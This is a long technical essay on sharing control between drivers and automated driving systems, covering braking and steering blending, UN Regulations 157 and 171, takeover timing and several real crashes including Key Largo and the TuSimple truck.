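With full control, the driver would have stopped the car in 61 metres. At a confidence of 0.95, the system's input has nineteen times the weight of the driver's, and the car hits the truck at almost its original speed.

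Better calibration isn't enough to prevent the crash. If the system is right only 80% of the time when it reports 0.95, using 0.80 instead reduces the impact speed from 67 to 57 mph. Treating the driver's braking as evidence isn't enough either. In the earlier Bayesian example, a hard press raised the probability of a hazard from 0.001 to 0.29. Software that used 0.29 as the driver's share would brake at 2.3 m/s² and hit the truck at about 51 mph. If a crash is 200 times as bad as a needless stop, the software should brake fully at a probability of 0.29. It brakes too gently because the formula averages the two commands and doesn't account for the harm if either is wrong.

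Averaging the driver's and the system's steering can turn two safe plans into a dangerous one. If the driver steers left around a stopped truck and the system steers right, the car goes straight into the truck when the two inputs are blended equally.

Some of this is easy to fix. For braking, the car can apply the harder of the two commands, which is close to what Regulation 171 requires when a driver brakes harder than the system. For steering, it can choose one of the two paths instead of averaging them, or keep the driver's share of control above a fixed minimum whenever the driver is attentive. The car then blends the two commands only for small disagreements, such as where to sit in the lane, where a midpoint is sensible.

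### Haptic shared control

In haptic shared control, the driver and the system both turn the same steering wheel, and the driver feels the system's contribution as a force in the hands. A simple version works like a spring:

$$\tau=k\,(\theta_{\text{system}}-\theta)$$

The motor's torque $\tau$ grows with the gap between the system's target angle and the wheel's actual angle, $\theta$, at a rate set by the stiffness $k$. Ignoring tyre forces, a driver holding the wheel 15 degrees from the target must apply 3 Nm if the stiffness is 0.2 Nm per degree, and 7.5 Nm if it is 0.5 Nm per degree.

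Here the driver can take more of the steering by pushing harder, so software doesn't have to set the driver's share. The driver's force also gives the system information, since a gentle pull to the right during a move to the left may be the first sign of a motorcycle in the blind spot. If the system instead blends its steering commands with the driver's, in a car whose wheel has no mechanical link to the tyres, it could override the driver without the driver feeling anything.

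But a stiff spring is hard to tell from resistance, and it pulls just as firmly when the system is wrong. If the stiffness rises with the system's confidence, an overconfident system pushes hardest when it most needs correcting.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared haptic sharing with a form of yielding called traded control. "Meaningful human control" is the principle that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people concerned, and that somebody should remain responsible for what it does. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. They sat in a fixed simulator with a virtual-reality headset and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane rural road. The car held 50 km/h by itself, and participants could only steer.

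In the haptic mode, driver and automation steered together throughout. In the traded mode, the automation stopped steering completely when the driver applied more than 0.2 Nm of torque. It gradually resumed steering once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second. Each participant drove four trials in each mode. In every trial, the automation followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened, and it gave no warning.

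Participants reacted faster in the haptic mode, by 1.33 standard deviations. Their peak steering force was 0.57 standard deviations lower, and they had slightly more time to spare at their closest approach to the motorcyclist, by 0.35 standard deviations. There was no evidence of a difference in how much the driver and automation opposed each other's steering, or in how smoothly the car moved. The more they opposed each other, the less participants felt the car had understood their intentions.

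The difference in reaction times is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team measured reaction time differently in the two modes. In the haptic mode, they measured until driver and automation first pushed against each other, and in the traded mode until the driver took authority. A driver who only held the wheel still while the automation turned it might therefore count as having reacted in the haptic mode. The difference in time to collision doesn't have this problem, but it is the smallest of the three differences.

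Participants also rated haptic sharing higher for having sufficient control, understanding the car and working together with it. These comparisons were exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests. The data confirmed one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings, and another was significant in the opposite direction. Participants who reacted later reported more control, which suggests that drivers' sense of control is a poor measure of how much control they have.

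George and colleagues describe the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method and say that neither mode represents the state of the art. In the experiment, the human was always right about the motorcyclist, so the results can't show how either mode would handle a driver who is wrong. The team leaves such cases, including emergency braking and vehicles in the blind spot, for later work.

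### Small corrections and willingness to steer

Some cars on sale already allow limited sharing of the steering. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, calls a system cooperative if the driver can adjust the car's position within the lane without losing lane centring. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were cooperative. General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stopped centring the car when the driver steered. Tesla drivers then had to switch Autopilot back on, while Super Cruise could resume by itself once the driver had centred the car and stopped steering.

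Owners watched three videos filmed from the driver's position and said what they would do. In one, the road was empty. In the other two, the car passed a pickup towing a trailer whose wheels touched the lane line, and in one of those two, the pickup also weaved.

| Situation | Owners of cooperative systems who would steer to one side | Owners of cooperative systems who would keep both hands off the wheel |
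|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 36% more likely | Similar |
| Steady pickup and trailer | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Weaving pickup and trailer | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

The comparisons with owners of the other systems are relative, so "48% less likely" could mean 26% of owners compared with 50%, or about 5% compared with 10%.

Most owners believed their system kept helping when they steered, whether or not it did. The difference therefore probably doesn't come from what they knew about the design. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people become less willing to steer when they have to reactivate the system after each small correction.

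That explanation is plausible, but each type of system came from only two manufacturers. Other differences between Ford and Nissan owners and Tesla and GM owners could have contributed, such as the cars' attention reminders or the kind of person who buys them. The survey also recorded what drivers intended to do, not how they drove. Cooperative steering doesn't guarantee that drivers will correct the car, since neither driver in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes steered away.

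Still, the survey and the simulator study both suggest that drivers stay readier to steer when they can nudge the car without ending the assistance. Neither study found a drawback to allowing this.

### Resisting

A system that resists keeps steering towards its own path, so the driver has to overcome its steering force. Any system with a steering override threshold resists to some degree, and a designer can add more resistance on purpose, for example when the driver steers towards an occupied lane.

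Resistance in the steering wheel helps the car tell whether a driver means to steer. A driver who has seen a truck keeps pushing against it, while a knee that bumps the wheel slides off. Suppose 90% of deliberate pushes last longer than half a second, but only 5% of accidental ones do. A deliberate push is then 18 times as likely as an accidental one to last that long. Resistance also protects against overreaction, since a violent pull on the wheel at 70 mph can spin a car that a gentler pull would have steered to safety.

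When the system resists the driver's steering, taking over requires more time, distance and effort. A driver with one hand on the wheel, or with weak arms, may never overcome the resistance, although the 50-newton cap limits the effort at Level 2. Resistance may also discourage drivers from steering at all, which was NHTSA's concern about Autopilot. In the Delft simulator, one participant said that feeling forced into certain moves made them feel less responsible.

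Resistance works best if it fades as the driver persists. The motor then never lets go suddenly while the driver is pushing hard.

### Refusing, and the child the car has not seen

When a system refuses the driver's input rather than resisting it, the driver cannot override it by pushing harder. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, allows this. Under paragraph 6.3.6, the system may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input on any control if it has detected an imminent collision risk "due to this driver input". The regulation defines such a risk as a situation leading to a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid.

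Under paragraph 6.2.5.3, the system may also delay its deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre until the imminent collision risk has gone. This delay alone doesn't let the system ignore the driver's steering. If a car is braking hard for a stopped vehicle and the driver steers round it into an empty lane, the steering can take effect while the system keeps braking. The two paragraphs permit these responses but don't require them, so a manufacturer could build a Level 3 car that always yields to the driver.

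A Level 3 driver who is legally allowed to read a book might look up, misjudge the scene and steer towards a lorry. The car has been monitoring the road the whole time and may have far better information about what is alongside, which is a good reason to let it refuse the driver's input.

Suppose a family has stopped on the hard shoulder with a puncture, and a child runs out from behind their car in front of an automated car. The automated car's driver has just looked up and swerves. Its sensors have not detected the child, who was hidden until a moment ago.

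If the next lane is empty, the swerve causes no imminent collision, so paragraph 6.3.6 gives the system no grounds to suppress it. Once the driver's steering exceeds the ordinary threshold, the car goes round the child. If another car is alongside, the system detects that the swerve will cause a collision and may suppress the steering, in which case the car hits the child. The same thing can happen when the car alongside is only a false detection, because paragraph 6.3.6 sets no minimum confidence for detections.

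It also requires the system to check whether obeying would cause a collision, but not whether refusing would. To compare the two risks, suppose that hitting the other car does 1 unit of harm and hitting the child does 10. The system is 98% sure that the other car is there, so the expected harm from obeying is 0.98 units. Suppose also that a swerve is as strong a sign of a hazard as the hard braking in the earlier example.

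| Estimated chance of a hazard before the swerve | Chance that the driver is looking | Estimate after the swerve | Expected harm from refusing | Lower harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.29 | 2.9 | Obey |
| 0.001 | 10% | 0.04 | 0.4 | Refuse |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 0.0004 | 0.004 | Refuse |

In these invented numbers, refusing the driver's input makes sense when the driver probably isn't looking. The first and last rows have the same attentive driver, and the swerve is equally good evidence of a hazard in both. The system obeys in the first row and refuses in the last only because it has become wrongly confident that the lane is empty.

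A system that suppresses a driver's swerve can still brake as hard as possible in its own lane, where the driver has probably seen something. At 60 km/h, the top speed that the original version of Regulation 157 allowed, braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in about 17 metres. At 70 mph it takes 61 metres, so the car would still hit a child 40 metres away at about 41 mph. Paragraph 6.3.6 doesn't require any such response to a suppressed input, but a careful designer would provide one.

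Regulation 171's rules on driver override have no matching exception. Once the driver's swerve passes the threshold, a Level 2 car must give it priority even if there is a car alongside, though separate emergency systems may still intervene. Giving the swerve priority protects the child but exposes the motorcyclist in the blind spot. That choice is defensible when the driver has been required to watch the road all along, but less so when the driver hasn't been watching.

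### Katy and Key Largo

Two fatal crashes show what can follow when a car does as the accelerator pedal tells it. Neither car ignored its driver.

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a person inside. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gives preliminary findings. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised). According to data recovered from the car, he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. The street had a 30 mph speed limit and ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on. It was daylight, and the road was dry.

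*Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. That is compatible with the NTSB's account, because a driver can override the speed of a system that is switched on. The headline adds that a human was steering. In its preliminary account, however, the NTSB attributes the override to the accelerator and doesn't say who or what was steering. The agency has not determined a probable cause, and NHTSA has opened its own investigation.

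It is also not known why the driver pressed the pedal. Drivers sometimes floor the accelerator when they mean to brake. In an earlier review of complaints about sudden acceleration in Teslas, NHTSA attributed every crash for which it had event data to this error. The Katy driver may have made the same mistake, but the review is not evidence of that. If the driver did, the system, by yielding at once, let the mistake lead to an impact at more than twice the speed limit.

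Most of what is public about the older Key Largo crash comes from a lawsuit. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

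McGee was pressing the accelerator. Both sides accepted that Autopilot stays engaged when a driver does this, according to a footnote by the judge quoted in CleanTechnica (2025). According to the same article, Tesla's position is that accelerating past the set speed disables certain features, particularly forward emergency braking. On that account, McGee's acceleration had disabled emergency braking while Autopilot was still on.

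Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla after bringing a separate claim against McGee, which they settled (Fortune, 2025). The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida granted only part of Tesla's motion to end the case without a trial. It held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

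In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensatory damages of $42.6 million, divided between the estate and Angulo, and punitive damages of $200 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it.

Tesla blames the driver. It argues that Autopilot had nothing to do with the crash because pressing the accelerator overrode it, according to the CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla*. Some of its supporters have developed the argument on appeal. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in July with three other business groups, lists the three things that the plaintiffs said the car lacked:

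- a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

The brief says that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that drivers who steer and accelerate would not expect the car to take control back. It also says that braking for hazards outside the lane would make cars brake for things that aren't there and risk being hit from behind.

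False braking is a real engineering problem, and both Ford and Uber have given it as a reason for restricting their systems, but it bears on only one of the three alleged defects. A car doesn't have to brake to keep Autopilot from engaging on an unsuitable road, or to detect that a driver is looking at the floor. Those two measures would act before the override, while the system could still withhold assistance.

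In September 2026, the plaintiffs also told the appeal court that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled the driver, McGee, about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A driver who thinks the car will stop for obstacles may keep a foot on the accelerator without realising that this removes the protection.

As of the latest report, dated 9 November 2026, the Eleventh Circuit had not decided the appeal. Tesla was urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The verdict establishes legal responsibility for now, but it doesn't show that emergency braking would have stopped the car in time.

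### Should emergency braking survive the accelerator?

A driver who presses the accelerator while the car brakes for a hazard may be right to override the braking. The hazard may be only a plastic bag. Or the car may be on a level crossing with a lowered barrier ahead and a train approaching, where continuing to brake could kill the occupants.

The UN rules on who controls the car differ by level of automation. Under paragraph 6.3.3 of Regulation 157, pressing the accelerator may override a Level 3 system's speed control, but the system must still meet the regulation's other requirements, which include avoiding preventable collisions. A driver with no hands on the wheel therefore can't use the accelerator to push the car into an obstacle. If the driver presses the accelerator while holding the wheel, the system switches off, but the car's separate emergency braking stays available.

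At Level 2, the driver can override speed control by pressing the accelerator. Paragraph 5.2.1 of Regulation 171 forbids the active assistance system from deactivating or suppressing emergency braking, but it does not restrict the driver. Regulation 152, the separate UN rule on emergency braking in cars, lets the driver interrupt the braking through a positive action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator fully (a kick-down).

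Pressing the accelerator fully does not reliably show that a driver is aware of the situation. Drivers who mistake the accelerator for the brake also press it fully, and they press hardest when they are most frightened. A driver looking for a phone may also press hard without having seen what is ahead.

The timing of an accelerator press is more informative than its depth. Suppose the emergency system estimates a 90% chance that a hazard is real. If the driver's foot was already down before the hazard appeared, as McGee's appears to have been, the press can't be a response to it, and the estimate should stay at 90%. Now suppose the driver hears the alarm, looks up and then presses the accelerator. If attentive drivers do this in 2% of real hazards and 40% of false alarms, the estimate should fall to 31%.

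Even 31% is far above the threshold at which braking is worthwhile if a crash is 200 times as bad as a needless stop. Letting a deliberate press override the system therefore has to be justified in other ways. The driver is responsible at Level 2, and stopping can be much more harmful than usual, as it is on the level crossing. These reasons apply to a driver who has seen the hazard and chosen to go on, but not to a press that began earlier.

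A sensible rule for Level 2 would keep emergency braking on if the driver was already pressing the accelerator when the alarm sounded. Only a new press would cancel the braking, and only if the driver appeared on camera to be looking at the road. A driver who lifts off and presses again on the level crossing would lose perhaps half a second. The rule wouldn't protect a driver who looks at the hazard and presses the wrong pedal. To guard against that mistake, the car could require a second press, or limit its acceleration while an obstacle blocks the road ahead.

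None of this helps if the system doesn't detect the obstacle. The Key Largo car would have had to brake for a vehicle parked off the road beyond an intersection, and the Katy car would have had to recognise a house as an obstacle. Emergency braking would have had a better chance in both crashes if the car had limited its speed earlier, while the driver was still pressing the accelerator.

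## Handing over control in time

A car that releases the steering as soon as its driver turns the wheel can still crash if the driver turns it too late. At 110 km/h, a car travels 30.6 metres a second. If the driver needs 4 seconds to take over, the car travels 122 metres in that time, and if the driver needs 10 seconds, it travels 306 metres.

### The stages of a takeover

To take over, a driver has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, move hands and feet to the controls, make a deliberate input, and then stabilise the car. These stages overlap, so a driver who hears an alarm while reading may grab the wheel before knowing what the alarm is for.

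Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers, mostly from Level 3 systems. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, so it leaves out the last stage, stabilising the car. Researchers usually count an input once the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. Two of the studies found that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes between situations, so most of the variation probably comes from how long they take to understand the road.

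In one earlier analysis covered by the review, of 520 cases from the literature, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. A car at 110 km/h travels 83 metres in that time. In another, 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers averaged only 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues take the difference as a sign that results from driving simulators may not carry over to real cars, though the drivers and situations probably differed too.

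| Drivers and situation | Mean takeover time (s) | Distance at 110 km/h (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, no other task, urgent, light traffic | 2.58 | 79 |
| Younger, no other task, urgent, heavy traffic | 3.52 | 108 |
| Younger, reading, not urgent, light traffic | 3.61 | 110 |
| Older, reading, not urgent, light traffic | 4.33 | 132 |

The first two rows come from one study and the last two from another, so only comparisons within each pair are reliable. Heavy traffic added almost a second. In the first study, a phone conversation added less than 0.2 seconds in light traffic, and older drivers were about as fast as younger ones.

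Some drivers take far longer than the mean, so a system designed for the average driver will fail many others. The times for the older drivers in the last row had a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If those times follow a lognormal distribution, which is often used for data with a long upper tail, about 8% of these drivers would need more than 7 seconds and about 1% more than 10.

### When the car gives no warning

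All these times are measured from the system's request to take over. If the system doesn't detect its own failure, it makes no request, and the driver has to notice the problem. The driver also has to decide that the car won't handle it, and that decision can take up most of the available time.

Suppose an attentive driver sees a stopped truck while the car is doing 110 km/h. The car normally brakes for stopped traffic at 3 m/s², so it needs 156 metres to stop. Until the car is 156 metres from the truck, the driver has no reason to think anything is wrong. Braking as hard as possible, at about 8 m/s², takes 58 metres. The driver therefore has 98 metres, or 3.2 seconds, to notice that the car hasn't started braking, decide to take over and press the brake pedal.

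If the car normally braked at 2 m/s², it would start braking 233 metres away, and the driver would have 5.7 seconds to notice that it had not started. Gentle, early braking therefore makes a failure easier to catch, and it also makes the ride more comfortable. The frontal Autopilot crashes that NHTSA studied suggest that an inattentive driver gains little from the extra time.

Some late interventions may be deliberate. According to SlashGear's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*, a former manager who is suing Tesla alleges that the company trained its test operators to wait until the last possible moment to intervene so that it could collect data. No court has ruled on the claim. A late intervention shows more of what the software would have done, but it leaves the operator less room for error.

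### The Houston Cybertruck

On 18 August 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck hit a concrete barrier on an overpass of Houston's Eastex Freeway. The driver, Justine Saint Amour, is suing Tesla. In her petition, quoted in *Justine Saint Amour v. Tesla*, she claims that the truck was on Autopilot and tried to drive straight ahead instead of following the road to the right. She says she disengaged the system and took the wheel, "but it was too late". Fox Business' *Video shows Cybertruck nearly drive mom and baby off overpass* quotes her lawyer, Bob Hilliard, as saying that the truck gave no warning and lacks a proper system for alerting drivers to take over.

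The petition calls the system "autopilot", while some reports call it Full Self-Driving. Both are driver assistance systems, and KPRC's *Houston driver sues Tesla after Cybertruck on Autopilot crashes into overpass* (2026) notes that the lawsuit describes the system as Level 2.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, answered on X: "Logs show driver disengaged Autopilot four seconds before crashing." Electrek's *Tesla says FSD was off before Cybertruck crash* quotes the post and adds that Hilliard accepts that his client disengaged the system before impact. In court, Tesla argues that the driver's negligence, or circumstances outside its control, caused the crash. These are all the parties' accounts, and the reports quote Musk's summary of the logs, not the logs themselves.

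The two sides agree that she took over before the crash but disagree about whether she had enough time. Electrek argues that four seconds is too short at highway speed. If the truck was doing 110 km/h, it was 122 metres from the barrier when she disengaged the system and could have stopped in 58 metres under full braking. That would have left her about two seconds to start braking and still stop before the barrier. Two seconds is not long for someone who has just discovered that the truck is going the wrong way, and steering round the bend at that speed might have been much harder than stopping.

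The petition doesn't include the truck's speed or what she was doing before she took over. The four seconds of manual control also don't show how quickly she reacted. If the truck should have started to slow or turn six seconds before the barrier, she took over within two seconds of the first sign of trouble, but if that sign came ten seconds before, she took six. The logs could help settle this if they include speed, steering angle and brake pressure for the whole approach.

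In the quoted passage of the petition, she does not claim that the truck resisted her or was slow to release the steering. So the crash is not an example of a system accepting an input too late, even though she uses the words "too late."

### How overconfidence uses up the time

A driving system that requests a takeover when it is uncertain will make the request late if it is overconfident. Suppose a car is set to alert its driver when it estimates more than a 10% chance that the lane is blocked. It is approaching a stopped truck at 110 km/h, and its evidence improves with proximity. Calibrated software will alert the driver earlier than software that puts the odds of a blocked lane ten times too low.

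| Distance to the truck (m) | Time left (s) | Calibrated estimate | Overconfident estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9.8 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 250 | 8.2 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 200 | 6.5 | 25% | 3.2% |
| 150 | 4.9 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.3 | 80% | 29% |

If the software checks at these distances, the calibrated version prompts the driver to take over at 250 metres. A driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds to respond starts braking 167 metres from the truck and stops easily. The overconfident version doesn't prompt the driver until 100 metres, so the same driver starts braking with 17 metres left and hits the truck at about 93 km/h. If the odds were a hundred times too low, the estimate at 100 metres would be under 4%, and the car would still not have prompted the driver.

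Here the car only alerts the driver, but it should also slow down by itself. The same estimate usually governs both responses, so when that estimate is overconfident, the car tends to brake late as well as alert the driver late. NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility concerns a similar problem with late alerts.

### What Regulation 157 requires while the car waits

UN Regulation 157 specifies what a car with Level 3 lane keeping must do between asking the driver to take over and stopping by itself. It calls the request a transition demand and the stop a minimum risk manoeuvre, better known as a minimal risk manoeuvre. The table follows the version that took effect in January 2023 and assumes the car stays at 110 km/h until the manoeuvre begins.

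| Time after the demand | Distance travelled (m) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. It keeps driving and shuts off any films or games on its own screens |
| 4 s at the latest | 122 | The car escalates the demand, which must now include a warning the driver can feel, such as a vibration or short jolts of the brakes |
| 10 s at the earliest | 306 | If the driver has not responded, the manoeuvre begins, with hazard lights and braking normally of no more than 4 m/s² |
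| About 17.6 s | 422 | The car stops, if it has braked at 4 m/s² throughout |

The driver can end the sequence at any point by overriding the system with a hand on the wheel. The driver can also end it by taking hold of the wheel in response to the demand, provided the system confirms that the driver is attentive.

The demand gives the driver ten seconds to take over, and is meant for problems such as bad weather, missing lane markings or roadworks, not for a truck 200 metres away. The system must keep driving during those ten seconds, and it must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it operates. If a collision is imminent, it must perform an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver.

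If an event is known in advance, such as the exit where the system's permitted road ends, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. At 110 km/h, that means at least 422 metres before the exit, unless the car slows down while waiting. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately. The regulation then requires it only to aim for a safe handover, since it may be unable to meet all the usual requirements.

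A driver who falls asleep also triggers the sequence, but slowly. The system checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and may count signs from the last 30 seconds. When it detects too few, it warns the driver, and if that has no effect it must issue a transition demand within 15 seconds. If each step takes as long as the rules allow and the manoeuvre starts ten seconds after the demand, the car travels about 1.8 km between the driver's last sign of being awake and coming to a stop.

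Where the car stops matters as much as the timing. A system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, because a car stopped in a fast lane is a hazard. It must normally wait three seconds before starting a lane change, and it may still stop in its own lane if changing lanes would be riskier. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver can't reactivate it until the car has been restarted.

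For unplanned events and failures, the regulation requires the system to issue a demand "upon detection". If the system has not detected the missing lane markings, it issues no demand and the ten seconds do not start.

### Asking earlier

The simplest remedy for late takeovers is an earlier request. The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. Many studies use 7 seconds, but the 11 that Liang and colleagues list recommend between 5 and 15. From ten of these, Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a buffer of another 6.00 seconds for completing the manoeuvre. At 110 km/h, a car travels 264 metres in those 8.65 seconds.

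That average may be too low. In eight of the 11 studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so an even longer one might have worked better. Drivers also use extra time when they have it. In one study, they took 2.07 seconds to respond with a 3-second budget and 3.47 seconds with an 11-second one. Drivers may therefore take over quickly because they feel rushed, even if they aren't ready.

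If a request comes very early, a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat it as a false alarm and stop responding to later ones. When a calibrated system requests a takeover at a 10% chance of a blocked lane, about nine in ten requests made near that threshold will be false alarms. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, then worsen when it becomes too long.

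One proposal is to set the time budget separately for each takeover, by predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. With a 6-second buffer, the average older driver who is reading would get 10.3 seconds, and an alert younger driver in light traffic would get 8.6 seconds. Steering sensors, pedal sensors and traffic information are well-tested inputs for the prediction. Cameras that track where the driver is looking are promising but less proven, and they can fail in poor light or when their view is blocked. The prediction also has to allow for drivers who are slow to take over, and the best buffer size for each situation is still unknown.

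The system can't ask the driver to take over before it has a reason to. If its sensors detect a stopped truck 200 metres ahead, a car travelling at 110 km/h can give the driver at most 6.5 seconds' warning, while one that has already slowed to 80 km/h because of fog can give 9. Maps and live traffic reports can warn of roadworks kilometres ahead, but they are little use for a truck that broke down a minute ago. When the system is unsure, slowing down therefore seems a better first response than relying on an earlier alarm, because it gives the driver more time even if they miss the alarm.

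### Letting go gradually

A driver holding the wheel may still not understand what is happening on the road. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to taking over safely. Yet Regulation 157 accepts similar signs before the system switches off in response to a takeover demand.

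Their own model predicts how well a person will drive in the first few seconds after a handover. It includes three human limits: drivers misjudge distances, react strongly to objects that are approaching fast, and act after a delay. For an object at distance $r$, the error in the driver's estimate has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma(r)=\min\left(\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+(kr)^2},\ \sigma_{\max}\right)$$

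where $\sigma_0$ is the error at close range, $k$ sets how fast it grows with distance, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is a cap that the model reaches at 150 metres. If we take 1 metre for the close-range error and 15 metres for the cap, a driver's estimate of a truck 60 metres away has a standard deviation of about 6 metres. Full braking from 110 km/h takes 58 metres, so an error of that size could make the driver brake too gently. A delay of 0.3 seconds uses up another 9 metres.

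The model adjusts these limits to the individual driver during the takeover. It tracks many possible versions of the driver and gives more weight to those whose predicted steering and braking match what the person is doing. Sun and colleagues tested it with 41 people in a vehicle-in-the-loop study, which links a real vehicle to simulated traffic. It detected more of the dangerous takeovers, and detected them earlier, than versions of the model that didn't adapt. The limits it inferred also rose and fell with eye-tracking measurements, which suggests it was detecting real changes in the driver.

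Letting the car correct a driver who is about to make a mistake could help after a requested takeover, when the system has detected that it has reached its limits and the driver is still working out what is happening. It is riskier after a failure the system did not detect, because a model that relies on the same sensors may flag a correct swerve as dangerous.

A more modest form of help is to release the steering gradually. Suppose the motor is applying 3 Nm to hold the car in a bend when the driver takes the wheel. If the motor stops at once, the driver must supply all 3 Nm immediately or the car will run wide. If the torque fades evenly over two seconds, the driver has to supply only 1.5 Nm after one second and can feel how much torque the bend requires.

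The fade should depend on how the takeover began. The car travels 61 metres in those two seconds, and if it was heading for a barrier, the fading support keeps steering it towards the barrier for part of that distance. A slow fade is sensible after a requested takeover in which the driver's steering roughly agrees with the system's. When the driver steers firmly against the system, the motor should stop applying force almost at once.

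### Keeping the controls within reach

A person can notice and understand a problem but have no quick way to act. At about noon on 8 November 2017, a driverless Navya shuttle carrying seven passengers and an attendant met a truck that was backing into an alley in downtown Las Vegas. According to NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, the shuttle detected the truck at 45 metres, tracked it continuously and began to slow at 30 metres. It was programmed to stop 3 metres from any obstacle. It had nearly stopped, 3.1 metres from the truck, by the time the attendant acted. The truck kept reversing and hit the shuttle, but nobody was hurt.

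The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals, and the attendant had to use a hand-held controller to drive it. He did not have quick access to the controller, which he could have used to sound the horn or move the shuttle, according to KNPR's *Feds* (2019). The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's decision to back into the alley, expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away. It listed as a contributing factor that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control, as quoted in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. The evidence is firmer than in the Houston case because these are official findings.

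The shuttle stopped as designed, but stopping doesn't prevent a collision when the obstacle keeps approaching. A truck reversing at 1 metre a second closes a 3-metre gap in 3 seconds. The attendant could have used the controller in that time if it had been in his hand or mounted beside him, but probably not if he had to fetch it. A fixed horn button would have been cheap to add. The software could also have sounded the horn automatically, since it was already tracking the truck.

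A driver can move out of reach of the controls, so Regulation 157 requires a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt.

### Clearing old commands

Drivers also hand control to the system, and an error at that moment can force them to take it back immediately. On 6 April 2022, a truck with TuSimple's automated driving system turned sharply left on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, crossed a lane and struck a concrete barrier. A safety driver was at the wheel, and nobody was injured.

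TuSimple told NHTSA that the driver and a test engineer had tried to engage the system although its computer unit had not been initialised, according to Tank Transport's *Feds reviewing autonomous truck mishap*. The better-known explanation is that the truck carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and that the system should have erased, according to the Wall Street Journal's description of an internal company report, quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking.

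The outdated command has been reported as a cause of the turn, but this is not an official finding. According to TuSimple (2023), the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates US trucking companies, investigated and closed the case without penalties, and NHTSA opened no investigation of its own. The lack of penalties doesn't establish what caused the turn.

At 110 km/h, a command that old would have been meant for a place 4.6 km back. Even an attentive driver has very little time to correct such a turn. A truck pointing 5 degrees off course at that speed moves sideways at 2.7 metres a second and crosses a 3.6-metre lane in 1.4 seconds. FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* reports that the safety driver tried to countersteer. TuSimple says he took control and prevented a worse crash, though the left front tyre and bodywork touched the barrier.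 These accounts don't establish whether the steering motor resisted his steering.

A designer can guard against old commands with a few checks. The limits here are invented:

```
when someone engages the system:
    delete every stored command
    if the self-check has not passed:  refuse
    if the first new command would turn the
       steering wheel by more than 2 degrees:  refuse

every 10 milliseconds while engaged:
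    if the newest command is over 0.1 s old:
        alert the driver
        hold the current path and start to slow
```

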